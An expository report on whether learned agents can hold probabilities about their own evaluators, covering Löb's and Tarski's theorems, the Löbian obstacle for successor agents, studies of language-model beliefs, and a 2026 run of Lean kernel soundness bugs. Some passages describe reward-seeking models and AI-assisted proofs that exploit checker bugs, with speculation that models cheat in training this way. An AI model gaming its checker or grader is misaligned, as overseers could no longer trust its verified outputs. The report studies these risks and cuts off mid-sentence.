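# Whether a learned agent can assign probability to claims about its own evaluators

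## What does it mean for an agent to have a probability about its evaluator?

A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward and not from hand-written rules. An evaluator is anything that judges the agent's outputs during training, and usually again in testing, such as a proof checker, a numerical reward signal, a set of unit tests, or a second model that scores answers. An agent that predicts its surroundings has a world-model, meaning whatever inside it represents how things are and what will happen next. The evaluator is part of those surroundings. Can the world-model hold claims about the evaluator, such as "it will accept this answer" or "what it accepts is true", and give them sensible probabilities? Logicians have been proving theorems that bear on this question since the 1930s. More recently, machine-learning researchers have begun to measure what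 language models believe about their evaluators. The two groups mean different things by "probability", so it is easy to misread one group's results as the other's.

An agent might be trained to write formal mathematical proofs and explain each one in ordinary English. A checker, which is a program with fixed rules, accepts or rejects the proof. A grader, which is a neural network trained on human ratings, passes or fails the explanation. Training rewards the agent for satisfying both. The checker's rules might fill a few pages, but nobody can write down the grader's rules, including the people who trained it.

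### Three kinds of claim

"The checker will accept this proof" is a behaviour claim, a claim about what an evaluator will output. Behaviour claims are the easy kind, at least in principle, because the agent can run a copy of the checker or submit the proof and wait. The agent can't work through the grader's rules by hand, but it receives a verdict on each explanation it submits, so it can use past verdicts to estimate the probability of the next one.

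"Whatever the checker accepts is true" is a claim about the evaluator's reliability, specifically the checker's soundness, because it relates the evaluator's verdicts to the truth. Seeing a thousand acceptances teaches an agent what the checker accepts. To learn whether the accepted theorems are true, the agent needs some other way to find out, which training may not supply. Logic also limits what the agent can prove. A consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, let alone its own soundness, and Löb's theorem tightens this restriction further. An agent that reasons entirely inside the checker's system therefore cannot prove that the checker is sound.

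Suppose the developers want to discourage overconfidence, so they let the grader read the agent's probabilities and set it to pass an explanation exactly when the agent gives less than a 50% chance to its passing. "The grader will pass this explanation" is now a self-dependent claim, one whose truth depends on the probability the agent gives it. The explanation fails if the agent says 80% and passes if it says 20%. More data will not help, because the agent may already know the grader's rule perfectly. If the rule is reversed, so that the grader passes whatever the agent thinks more likely than not to pass, 0 and 1 are both right and no evidence favours either. The claim is still a behaviour claim, since it concerns what the grader will output, so self-dependence can affect even claims that would otherwise be easy.

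### Being shaped by an evaluator without representing it

All of this presupposes that the agent has some view of its evaluator, but it may not have one. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that people who work on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a system by reward, often assume too readily that it does. On his account, reward is a signal that updates the network by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. If those computations were about trash and trash cans, the update strengthens dispositions to put trash in trash cans. As he put it, "Reward does not automatically spawn thoughts about reward". Someone might object that an early agent could think "if I put this away, I will get reward" and have that thought reinforced. Turner replied that, if the training room were blue, we would have as much reason to expect the agent to think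 "if I put this away, the wall will be blue". Both thoughts would accompany success, and nothing in the update rule singles out the one about reward.

He made a similar point about selection. Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward in training. If the checker accepts only valid proofs, then selecting for proofs it accepts also selects for valid proofs. The proof-writing agent could end up with habits that fit the checker closely, such as declaring every variable and avoiding steps that time out, without representing the checker at all. Such an agent would have no probability about its evaluator, not even an inaccurate one.

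Turner restricted the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a learned model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. That seems right for some designs. An algorithm that plans by predicting future reward contains a representation of reward because somebody built one in. Language models raise a different difficulty, which Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed. They are pretrained on a large body of text before reinforcement learning begins, so a model that has read about reward functions and unit tests may already have thoughts about graders for the reward to strengthen. These objections leave a weaker claim, that training by reward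 is not enough on its own to create a belief about reward, and whether a particular model has such a belief is an empirical question.

An agent can also represent its evaluator without caring about it. Turner's trash-collecting robot may know that a button delivers its reward and still have no inclination to press it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so success at a task can't show which kind of model it is. To tell them apart, the researchers train two copies of a model on documents that describe opposite grader preferences, then compare what the copies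 do. Some checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 shifted towards the preference described in their documents. The method detects only beliefs that affect behaviour, so it would find no difference between copies of a model that represented its grader but ignored it.

### Three senses of "assigning a probability"

Even if the agent represents the checker, saying that it gives an 80% probability to "the checker will accept this proof" could mean several things.

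The agent might state a probability when asked. This stated probability is the easiest kind to collect, but there are reasons to doubt it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found a persistent gap between the confidence recovered from a language model's token probabilities (the weights it gives to each possible next piece of text) and the confidence it puts into words. The confidence put into words was less reliable and more often too high. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni (2025) found that the degrees of belief models report do not satisfy the basic axioms of probability. The same paper cites Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that a system should meet conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before anyone credits it with beliefs, and one verbal report is not enough to meet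 them.

Or the agent might have an internal state that steers its behaviour as an 80% degree of belief would. It submits the proof when a rejection costs little, keeps revising when a rejection costs a lot, and takes a bet on acceptance at even odds but not at ruinous ones. Call this its working probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a test for it. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains (whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, who is the werewolf in a party game, which way a social-science experiment came out) and asked for 16 different outputs on each case. Some were probability judgments and others were decisions. They then asked whether one hidden number per case, $z$, could account for all 16. For a yes-or-no decision $j$ their model was

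$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for that decision. The formula is deliberately rigid. With a flexible enough one, a single real number could encode any behaviour whatever, and calling it a belief would explain nothing.

A single hidden number, $z$, predicted the outputs of the most capable models well. When Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from some outputs and used it to predict the others, the predictions ordered cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Predictions also carried over to new framings of the same decision. "Act if the probability exceeds 33%", "a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm" and a bet at 2:1 all imply the same threshold, and strong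 models mostly treated them alike. Weaker models did much worse. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of $z$, especially in strong models.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models often don't act on the confidence they state. They let models answer a question or abstain, with one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, a model with confidence $c$ should answer only if $c \ge \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is about 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose. On a set of very hard exam questions, at penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, and its choices matched the rule only about a quarter of the time. When Wang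 and colleagues applied the rule to each model's own stated confidence, all ten models on that exam lost fewer points.

The two results can both be right. Smolin and Wilder found that coherence rises with capability, and the models Wang and colleagues tested include several small ones that newer systems have since surpassed. The tasks also differ. Whether a patient has kidney disease is a question about someone else, while abstaining goes against what Wang and colleagues suspect is a deep-seated tendency to always answer. "The checker will accept this proof" is a claim about the agent's own work, so it is closer to the abstention case. We therefore shouldn't assume that coherence on the kidney disease task carries over to claims about evaluators.

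Logicians use "probability" in another sense, which this report calls formal probability. A formal probability is a function $P$ that gives a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language, including the infinitely many sentences that nobody will ever write down. The theorems about self-reference concern formal probabilities, while the experiments on language models measure stated and working ones. We therefore can't predict what a model will reply about one particular sentence from a proof that no formal probability can have some property. We also can't conclude that a model has a function on every sentence because it behaves coherently over 500 patients.

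### Coherence, calibration and Bayes' rule

A formal probability is coherent when it obeys the laws of probability and logic. Contradictions get 0, anything provable gets 1, logically equivalent sentences get the same number, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. The requirement about equivalent sentences is severe because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, it assumes that the agent is logically omniscient and recognizes every logical entailment.

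That supposition fits the proof-writing agent poorly. Whether the checker accepts a given text is the outcome of a finite computation, and even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove the answer either way. A coherent agent that was certain of that theory would therefore have to give every such claim probability 0 or 1 before running anything. A real agent that assigns 80% has all the relevant facts but has not finished the calculation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this logical uncertainty and list it among the open problems for agents that are smaller than the world they reason about.

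An agent is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its claims come true, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 70% are true. An agent can be coherent but badly calibrated. It can also be well calibrated but useless, for example if it gives the checker's overall acceptance rate as its probability for every proof. Calibration suits claims about the checker's behaviour because there are many of them and each gets a verdict. It doesn't suit "the checker is sound", which is a single claim with no frequency to compare the agent's probability with.

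Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise a probability on new evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

Suppose an agent is 60% confident that its explanation is correct, and believes that the grader passes 90% of correct explanations and 10% of wrong ones. If the explanation passes, the agent should become about 93% confident that it is correct. If the agent had instead believed that the grader passes 60% of wrong explanations, the same pass would have raised its confidence only to about 69%. These pass rates are reliability claims, and the agent cannot establish them from passes alone. Reliability claims therefore matter even to an agent that only wants to know whether its own work is good.

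### How a theory can talk about its own sentences

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, with a mechanical procedure for recognising each. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A program can therefore check a proof, as the checker in the example does. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

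Theories of arithmetic are about numbers, but they can express claims about their own sentences if those sentences are coded as numbers. Panu Raatikainen explains the method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. Each symbol gets a number, and elementary number theory is used to combine the numbers for a sequence of symbols into one number, the code of the formula. The code of $A$ is written $\ulcorner A \urcorner$. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they get codes as well, and "$x$ is the code of a proof of the formula with code $y$" becomes a statement of arithmetic. So does "some proof of the formula with code $y$ exists", usually written $\text{Prov}(y)$. The theory can settle whether a proof checker accepts a particular proof. If the checker would accept some proof of a given formula, the theory can establish that too, but if it would accept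 none, the theory may be unable to establish that. This difference matters for claims about behaviour.

The diagonal lemma takes the last step. For any property $A(x)$ that the theory $F$ can express, there is a sentence $D$ for which $F$ proves

$$D \leftrightarrow A(\ulcorner D \urcorner).$$

The construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* relies on substitution. Putting a number into a formula's blank is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can describe it, and the number can be the formula's own code. Let $B(x)$ be the formula "if you take the formula with code $x$ and put $x$ into its blank, the code of the resulting sentence has property $A$". This formula also has a code, $k$. Putting $k$ into the blank of $B$ gives a sentence $D$, which amounts to "the code of the sentence you get by putting $k$ into the formula with code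 $k$ has property $A$". The sentence it describes is $D$ itself, so $D$ is equivalent to the claim that $D$'s own code has property $A$.

Raatikainen warns against relying on logicians' common gloss of $D$ as "I have property $A$". The lemma provides only a provable equivalence, so the two sides have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning.

Let $A(x)$ be "the checker accepts no proof of the sentence with code $x$", where the checker accepts exactly the proofs of $F$. The lemma yields a sentence $G$ that $F$ proves equivalent to "the checker accepts no proof of $G$". If the checker accepted a proof of $G$, then $F$ would prove $G$. But an acceptance is a finite fact that $F$ can verify, so $F$ would also prove that the checker accepts a proof of $G$, and hence prove the negation of $G$. So if $F$ is consistent, the checker never accepts a proof of $G$, and $G$ is true. This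 is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It also shows that a consistent theory can be unsound. Since $F$ does not prove $G$, adding the negation of $G$ to $F$ as an axiom gives a theory that is still consistent but proves something false.

Now let $A(x)$ be "the agent gives the sentence with code $x$ a probability below one half". If the agent computes its probabilities with a program that always returns an answer, arithmetic can express this property, because it can represent anything such a program computes. The lemma then gives a sentence that is true exactly when the agent assigns it a probability below one half, so the agent faces the same problem as the one with the rigged grader, even though no developer rigged anything.

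## Can an agent prove that its checker is sound?

Suppose the proof-writing agent reasons in the same formal theory, $T$, that its checker enforces, and that $T$ is consistent and contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. $T$ proves that the diagonal sentence $G$ is equivalent to "the checker accepts no proof of $G$", and, as shown above, the checker never accepts a proof of $G$. The argument for this used only elementary facts about finite strings of symbols, so it can be carried out in $T$, and $T$ therefore proves "if $T$ is consistent, then $G$". If $T$ also proved its own consistency, it would prove $G$, and the checker would accept that proof. $T$ therefore can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which holds for every consistent theory of this kind.

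Consistency means only that the checker accepts no proof of $0=1$. The agent would also like to know that the checker is sound, meaning that everything it accepts is true. By Tarski's theorem, $T$ cannot express soundness in a single sentence, so the agent has to settle for an infinite list containing $\Box A \to A$ for each sentence $A$, where $\Box A$ means that the checker accepts some proof of $A$. How much of this list can $T$ prove?

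### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if $T$ proves $\Box A \to A$, then $T$ proves $A$. So the agent can prove "if the checker accepts a proof of $A$, then $A$ is true" only when it can also prove $A$ itself.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) recounts that Löb was working on a question of Leon Henkin's. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence $H$ equivalent to its own provability. $H$ amounts to the claim that the checker accepts some proof of $H$. $T$ proves $\Box H \to H$, since that is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem $T$ proves $H$, and the claim is true.

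The proof needs three facts about $\Box$, where $T \vdash A$ means that $T$ proves $A$:

- Necessitation: if $T \vdash A$, then $T \vdash \Box A$. The agent can run the checker on the proof and record the result.
- Distribution: $T \vdash \Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$. Two accepted proofs can be joined into a longer one.
- Introspection: $T \vdash \Box A \to \Box\Box A$. This is necessitation again, carried out inside $T$.

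Now assume $T \vdash \Box A \to A$. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence $L$ such that $T \vdash L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to A)$. Roughly, $L$ means "if the checker accepts a proof of $L$, then $A$".

1. $T \vdash L \to (\Box L \to A)$, which is half of the equivalence.
2. $T \vdash \Box(L \to (\Box L \to A))$, by necessitation.
3. $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box(\Box L \to A)$, by distribution.
4. $T \vdash \Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box A)$, by distribution again.
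5. $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box\Box L$, by introspection.
6. $T \vdash \Box L \to \Box A$, from lines 4 and 5.
7. $T \vdash \Box L \to A$, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. $T \vdash L$, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. $T \vdash \Box L$, by necessitation.
10. $T \vdash A$, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7. The earlier lines hold for any $A$, including false ones. Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which $A$ is $0=1$. In that case, $\Box A \to A$ is the claim that $T$ is consistent, and Löb's theorem implies that if $T$ proves its own consistency, it also proves $0=1$.

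The difficulty remains even if the agent's resources are limited. Ahrenbach describes Andrew Critch's version of the theorem, in which every proof has bounded length.

### Correct code and sound axioms

For everything the checker accepts to be true, the checker must accept exactly the texts that are proofs in $T$, and the axioms of $T$ must be true.

Löb's theorem does not rule out a proof that the checker accepts exactly the $T$-proofs. The checker is a program of a few pages, and the agent can often prove this in $T$ by working through the program's branches and using induction on the length of the text. But if an axiom of $T$ is false, the checker will accept false theorems even if the agent has a valid proof that the checker implements $T$.

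A proof of soundness inside $T$ wouldn't reassure someone who doubted $T$, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof would show that $T$ is inconsistent.

Testing can't supply the missing proof either, as *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains. "The checker accepts some proof of $A$" is a $\Sigma_1$ statement, which asserts that something a program can verify exists, so one accepted proof establishes it. "The checker accepts no proof of $0=1$" is a $\Pi_1$ statement, a claim about every possible text. One counterexample refutes it, but no finite list of harmless texts establishes it. The paper also proves that a cleverer search can't remove this limit. If no algorithm can decide which problems in a class have answers, then any search that tests a computable guesser's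 proposals with a checker and stops after a computable number of tries will report failure on infinitely many problems that do have answers. So an agent that searches for a contradiction in $T$ and finds none has some evidence that $T$ is consistent, depending on how good the search was, but it doesn't have a proof.

The agent can still prove a lot about soundness. Whenever it has proved $A$, it can trivially prove $\Box A \to A$. Given enough time, it can prove that the checker accepts no proof of $0=1$ shorter than some fixed length, by running the checker on every text below that length. It can also prove that weaker systems are sound. For example, standard set theory proves the soundness of Peano arithmetic, the usual theory of the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms and proves the soundness of any finite set of them, but it can't combine those results into one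 proof that covers every finite set.

A stronger theory can prove that $T$ is sound. The simplest such theory adds every sentence $\Box A \to A$ to $T$ as an axiom. But an agent that adopts this theory relies on a larger set of axioms, whose soundness it can't prove, and if $T$ is unsound, so is the larger theory.

### Trust that shrinks with each successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) ran into this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* while modelling agents that build other agents. An agent "tiles" if it will approve building agents very similar to itself, which in turn approve building similar agents. Suppose that an agent acts only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe, and that it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule.

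The parent can't list the successor's future actions and prove each one safe, because the successor is supposed to work out what to do in situations the parent hasn't considered. The parent instead needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe in $T$ is in fact safe. This guarantee amounts to saying that $T$ is sound for a large family of sentences, and by Löb's theorem the parent can prove it only for actions it could already prove safe by itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

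The parent could instead build a successor with a weaker theory. Start from a base theory $T_0$, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ together with every sentence "if $T_n$ proves $A$, then $A$". An agent that reasons in $T_5$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_4$, which can approve one in $T_3$, and so on down to $T_0$, where the agent cannot approve any successor. Each generation trusts a weaker theory than its parent did, which is the opposite of what we want from a self-improving system.

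Researchers have since proposed several workarounds. In one, the parent judges its successor by the rule the successor follows. The parent may well be able to prove that the successor acts only on $T$-proofs of safety, since this is a claim about the successor's code. But the parent then no longer proves that the successor's actions are safe, and no descendant may ever adopt a better logic. Fallenstein proposed adding a symbol $\kappa$ to the theory to stand for an unspecified number. The parent proves that things will stay safe for $\kappa$ steps, and it trusts the successor's proofs for $\kappa - 1$ steps. Because $\kappa$ has no stated value, every generation can use the same theory, but the guarantee covers only a finite number of steps.

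*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) applies Löb's theorem to programs that read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One such program cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if their search limit is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on proving the other's. It is provable from their code that a short enough proof of mutual cooperation would make both cooperate, and the bounded form of Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The paper assumes throughout that the proof system is sound. The programs never establish this, and if the system were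 unsound, a program could find a proof that its opponent will cooperate and still be exploited.

The same mechanism can also make an agent choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between a \$5 note and a \$10 note by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. Let $P$ be "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the \$5, and then $P$ would be true, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true in logic. The agent can prove all of this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$. If it searches for long enough, it takes the \$5, even though its checker made no mistake.

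### Do real agents need proof?

A common reply to the Löbian obstacle is that no real agent demands proof before it acts. People trust colleagues, textbooks and their own memory on much weaker grounds. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem concerns what $T$ proves, and an agent that assigns 99.9% probability to "my successor's conclusions are true" has not claimed to prove anything. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of that sort for agents that maximize expected value.

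Defenders of the proof-based approach worried that small risks would add up if an agent relied on such confidence repeatedly. If each rewrite of an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that a thousand rewrites all go well is about 37%. For a billion rewrites to be likely to all go well, the risk per rewrite would have to be far below one in a billion, and ordinary judgment seems unable to give that much confidence.

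This worry is reasonable, but it supports the case for formal proof less than it seems to. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If all the rewrites rest on the same axioms, those axioms are either sound every time or unsound every time, so the risk from them doesn't grow with the number of rewrites. Even with a formal proof that a rewrite is safe, an agent still has to estimate how likely it is that the axioms are true and the checker has no bug. Löb's theorem prevents the agent from replacing that estimate with a proof, but it leaves open whether a computable learner can arrive at well-founded confidence of this kind, which is a question for learning theory.

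### Logics without introspection

Ahrenbach's response was to change the logic. Philosophers and computer scientists commonly model belief and knowledge with operators that behave much like $\Box$, where $B A$ means "the agent believes $A$" and $K A$ means "the agent knows $A$". The standard systems accept necessitation, distribution and introspection (an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it). Ahrenbach points out that Löb's theorem follows from these once the agent can also consider self-referential sentences. The standard systems also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, $K A \to A$, and combined with Löb's theorem this makes every sentence known. For belief, they usually assume that an agent never believes a contradiction, which together with Löb's theorem implies that it does believe one.

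Ahrenbach keeps those axioms but replaces introspection with a weaker requirement, that an agent believes $A$ only if its knowing $A$ is compatible with what it believes. A second version requires only that its knowing $A$ be compatible with what it knows. Agents in these logics can believe something without believing that they believe it, and know something without knowing that they know it. He thinks this suits limited, humanlike reasoners.

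The proposal doesn't fully achieve its aim, because the knowledge operator leads to a contradiction even without introspection. Let $D$ be a diagonal sentence equivalent to $\neg K D$. If the agent knew $D$, then $D$ would be true, so the agent wouldn't know $D$. Hence the agent doesn't know $D$. But this conclusion is equivalent to $D$, so we have proved $D$ in the logic, and by necessitation the agent knows $D$, which is a contradiction. Philosophers call this the knower paradox. The derivation doesn't work for the belief operator, because beliefs can be false.

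A more basic problem is that the proof-writing agent can't drop introspection about its checker, because the checker's acceptance of a proof of $A$ is a finite fact that $T$ can verify. Ahrenbach's logics describe how an agent might hold beliefs in general, but they don't make it easier to prove a checker sound.

### Checkers that verify themselves

Proof assistants are programs that help people write formal proofs and then check them, usually with a small core called the kernel. Developers have made surprising progress towards verifying the assistants themselves, in some cases using the same assistant they were verifying.

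In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to prove two results about its own kernel, which is about 400 lines long. Working in the ordinary system, he proved that HOL Light's logic is consistent if the axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite collection exists, is removed. He then added an axiom that provides a much larger collection and used it to prove that the full logic is consistent. In both cases the proving system was stronger than the system it proved consistent, as Gödel's theorem requires. Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel, not the running program, and left out the rules for introducing definitions.

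The MetaCoq project did something similar for Coq, a proof assistant now known as Rocq. In 2020 its members published a checker for Coq's core language, written in Coq, with a proof in Coq that it follows the language's written rules. They had to assume that every well-formed computation in the language ends. That assumption implies that Coq is consistent, so they couldn't have proved it in Coq unless Coq were inconsistent. They therefore proved one half of soundness, that the code is correct, and explicitly assumed the other half, that the rules are sound.

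In 2019, Mario Carneiro published a mathematical account of the theory underlying Lean, the proof assistant that now attracts the most interest from AI companies. He proved the theory consistent using set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. He and others are now building Lean4Lean, a second kernel for Lean, written in Lean, which they intend to verify against an account of this kind. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a forum post by two researchers, one of the last parts still to be formalised is inductive types, the mechanism by which users define structures such as lists and trees.

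### Five bugs in a month

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative project in algebra that used Lean, defines a soundness bug as a kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement. In practice, the test is whether anyone can get the kernel to accept a proof of False, from which every other statement follows. The report calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". MetaCoq's developers estimate that Coq has historically had about one critical bug a year, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

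In the summer of 2026, people began using strong language models to search Lean's kernel for bugs. Between 22 July and 21 August, its developers released fixes for five soundness bugs. Patrick Hulin found the first using GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would have had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs, which uses a tool called comparator to check the finished proof separately.

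The second bug also got past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers trace the error to inductive types. When one type definition was nested inside another, the kernel could drop certain arguments before checking them, and an ill-formed argument in that position made it possible to prove False. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a small example on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

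Kumar's false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. That version had its own bug, different from Lean's, which nanoda's developer had fixed only a week earlier. Kumar's AI-assisted proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel never inspected it. Lean4Lean shared Lean's bug because its code for inductive types is a port of Lean's.

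Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the remaining three bugs using the company's internal models and reported them. The notes for Lean 4.33.1 give the details (Lean, 2026). In the first, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later results depend on which checks had already been run. In the second, the kernel failed to reject a term whose type it couldn't determine. The third was in the memory system rather than the logic. A 32-bit counter could overflow, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory an attacker could use this to prove False. Nanoda caught the exploits of the first bug and was immune to the third, but it accepted the bogus proof based on the second.

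All five were mistakes in the implementation, whose correctness an agent could in principle prove. Nobody has yet found a contradiction in Lean's underlying theory, whose consistency Löb's theorem puts beyond the agent's proof. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, however, because identifying an implementation mistake requires a specification to compare against, and according to a complaint in the forum post, parts of Lean's theory amount to "whatever the kernel accepts".

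The rate of five bugs in a month depends on how hard people were looking, so the agent can't treat it as the chance that a given accepted theorem is false. Selsam's three bugs need a deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source (Lean, 2026). For a mathematician writing ordinary proofs, the risk from bugs like these is tiny. But when an agent is trained by reward, training strengthens whatever the checker accepts, including a proof that exploits a bug. The probability of unsoundness that the agent assigns should therefore depend on how the proof was produced as well as on the checker.

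A second checker helps, but by less than it would if the two checkers' errors were independent. Suppose Lean's kernel and nanoda each wrongly accept one in a thousand of an agent's bad proofs. With independent errors, both would accept about one in a million. But of the four bugs whose effect on nanoda the developers reported, one directly made it accept a bad proof. If one in four kernel exploits also works on nanoda, both checkers accept one bad proof in 4,000. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the Collatz proof shows that someone can also combine two unrelated bugs on purpose.

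Max and Thomas, the researchers who wrote the forum post, have bet \$256 on whether such a flaw could go unnoticed. Max wins if, within a year, somebody posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who discuss it take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Max expects reward to push models towards such exploits, and he wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of the reported bugs while trying to cheat in training. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that people will notice quickly because Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, when someone writes out the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

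## Can an agent's language speak of its own truth and its own probabilities?

The proof-writing agent had to treat its checker's soundness as an infinite list of claims because its language has no word for "true". With such a word, it could write "every sentence the checker accepts is true" as one sentence and ask how probable that is. The word would have to satisfy, for every sentence $A$ of the agent's own language,

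$$T \vdash \text{True}(\ulcorner A \urcorner) \leftrightarrow A.$$

For example, "2 + 2 = 4" would count as true exactly if 2 + 2 = 4. No consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can meet the requirement.

### The liar sentence

Applying the diagonal lemma to the property of not being true gives a sentence $\lambda$, which logicians call the liar, such that $T \vdash \lambda \leftrightarrow \neg\text{True}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$. The requirement above, with $\lambda$ in place of $A$, gives $T \vdash \text{True}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner) \leftrightarrow \lambda$. So $T$ proves that $\lambda$ is true if and only if it is not true, which makes $T$ inconsistent.

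This is a simple form of Tarski's undefinability theorem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, state a version in which no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, whether or not $T$ proves them. The proof is much the same, since any candidate formula misclassifies its own liar sentence.

The theorem implies that the agent can't express fully general claims about truth in its own language. For example, it can't state that the checker is sound, or that 70% of the claims to which the agent assigns 70% probability are true, if those claims can be any sentences.

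The agent can still talk about truth within limits. Logicians rank arithmetical sentences by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate at the front. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that truth is definable for the sentences of any fixed rank, though not for all of them at once. The liar sentence built from such a definition always falls outside the sentences the definition covers. "The checker accepts some proof of $A$" needs only one "there is", so Tarski's theorem doesn't stop the agent from talking about the truth of behaviour claims like this one. The agent can also write, in one sentence, that the checker is right about every theorem up to rank 3, or rank 300, but no rank covers everything the checker might accept.

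*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two standard responses to the liar paradox. The more popular one is to discuss a language's truth in a second, richer language, whose own truth needs a third, and so on. This gives an agent a ladder of languages much like the ladder of theories $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$, and no language on it has a predicate for its own truth. The other response is to leave some sentences, including the liar, undefined, meaning neither true nor false. The language then has no predicate for whether a sentence is undefined, and many sentences that matter for self-reference are undefined along with the contrived ones.

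### A symbol for the agent's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a third response in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which grew out of a MIRI workshop. Their language has a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences but no predicate for its own truth. MIRI called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

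Start with a consistent theory $T$ and add a new symbol, $\text{Pr}$, to its language. Let $P$ be the agent's formal probability over all sentences of the enlarged language, including those that contain $\text{Pr}$. $P$ is the function itself, and $\text{Pr}$ is the agent's name for it. Coherence alone does not connect the two. As the forum post *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains, a coherent agent could give $\varphi$ probability 1 while being certain that $\text{Pr}(\varphi)$ is not 1. (From here on, the corner marks for codes are left out.)

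To make the agent know its own probabilities, we might require, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a \le b$, that

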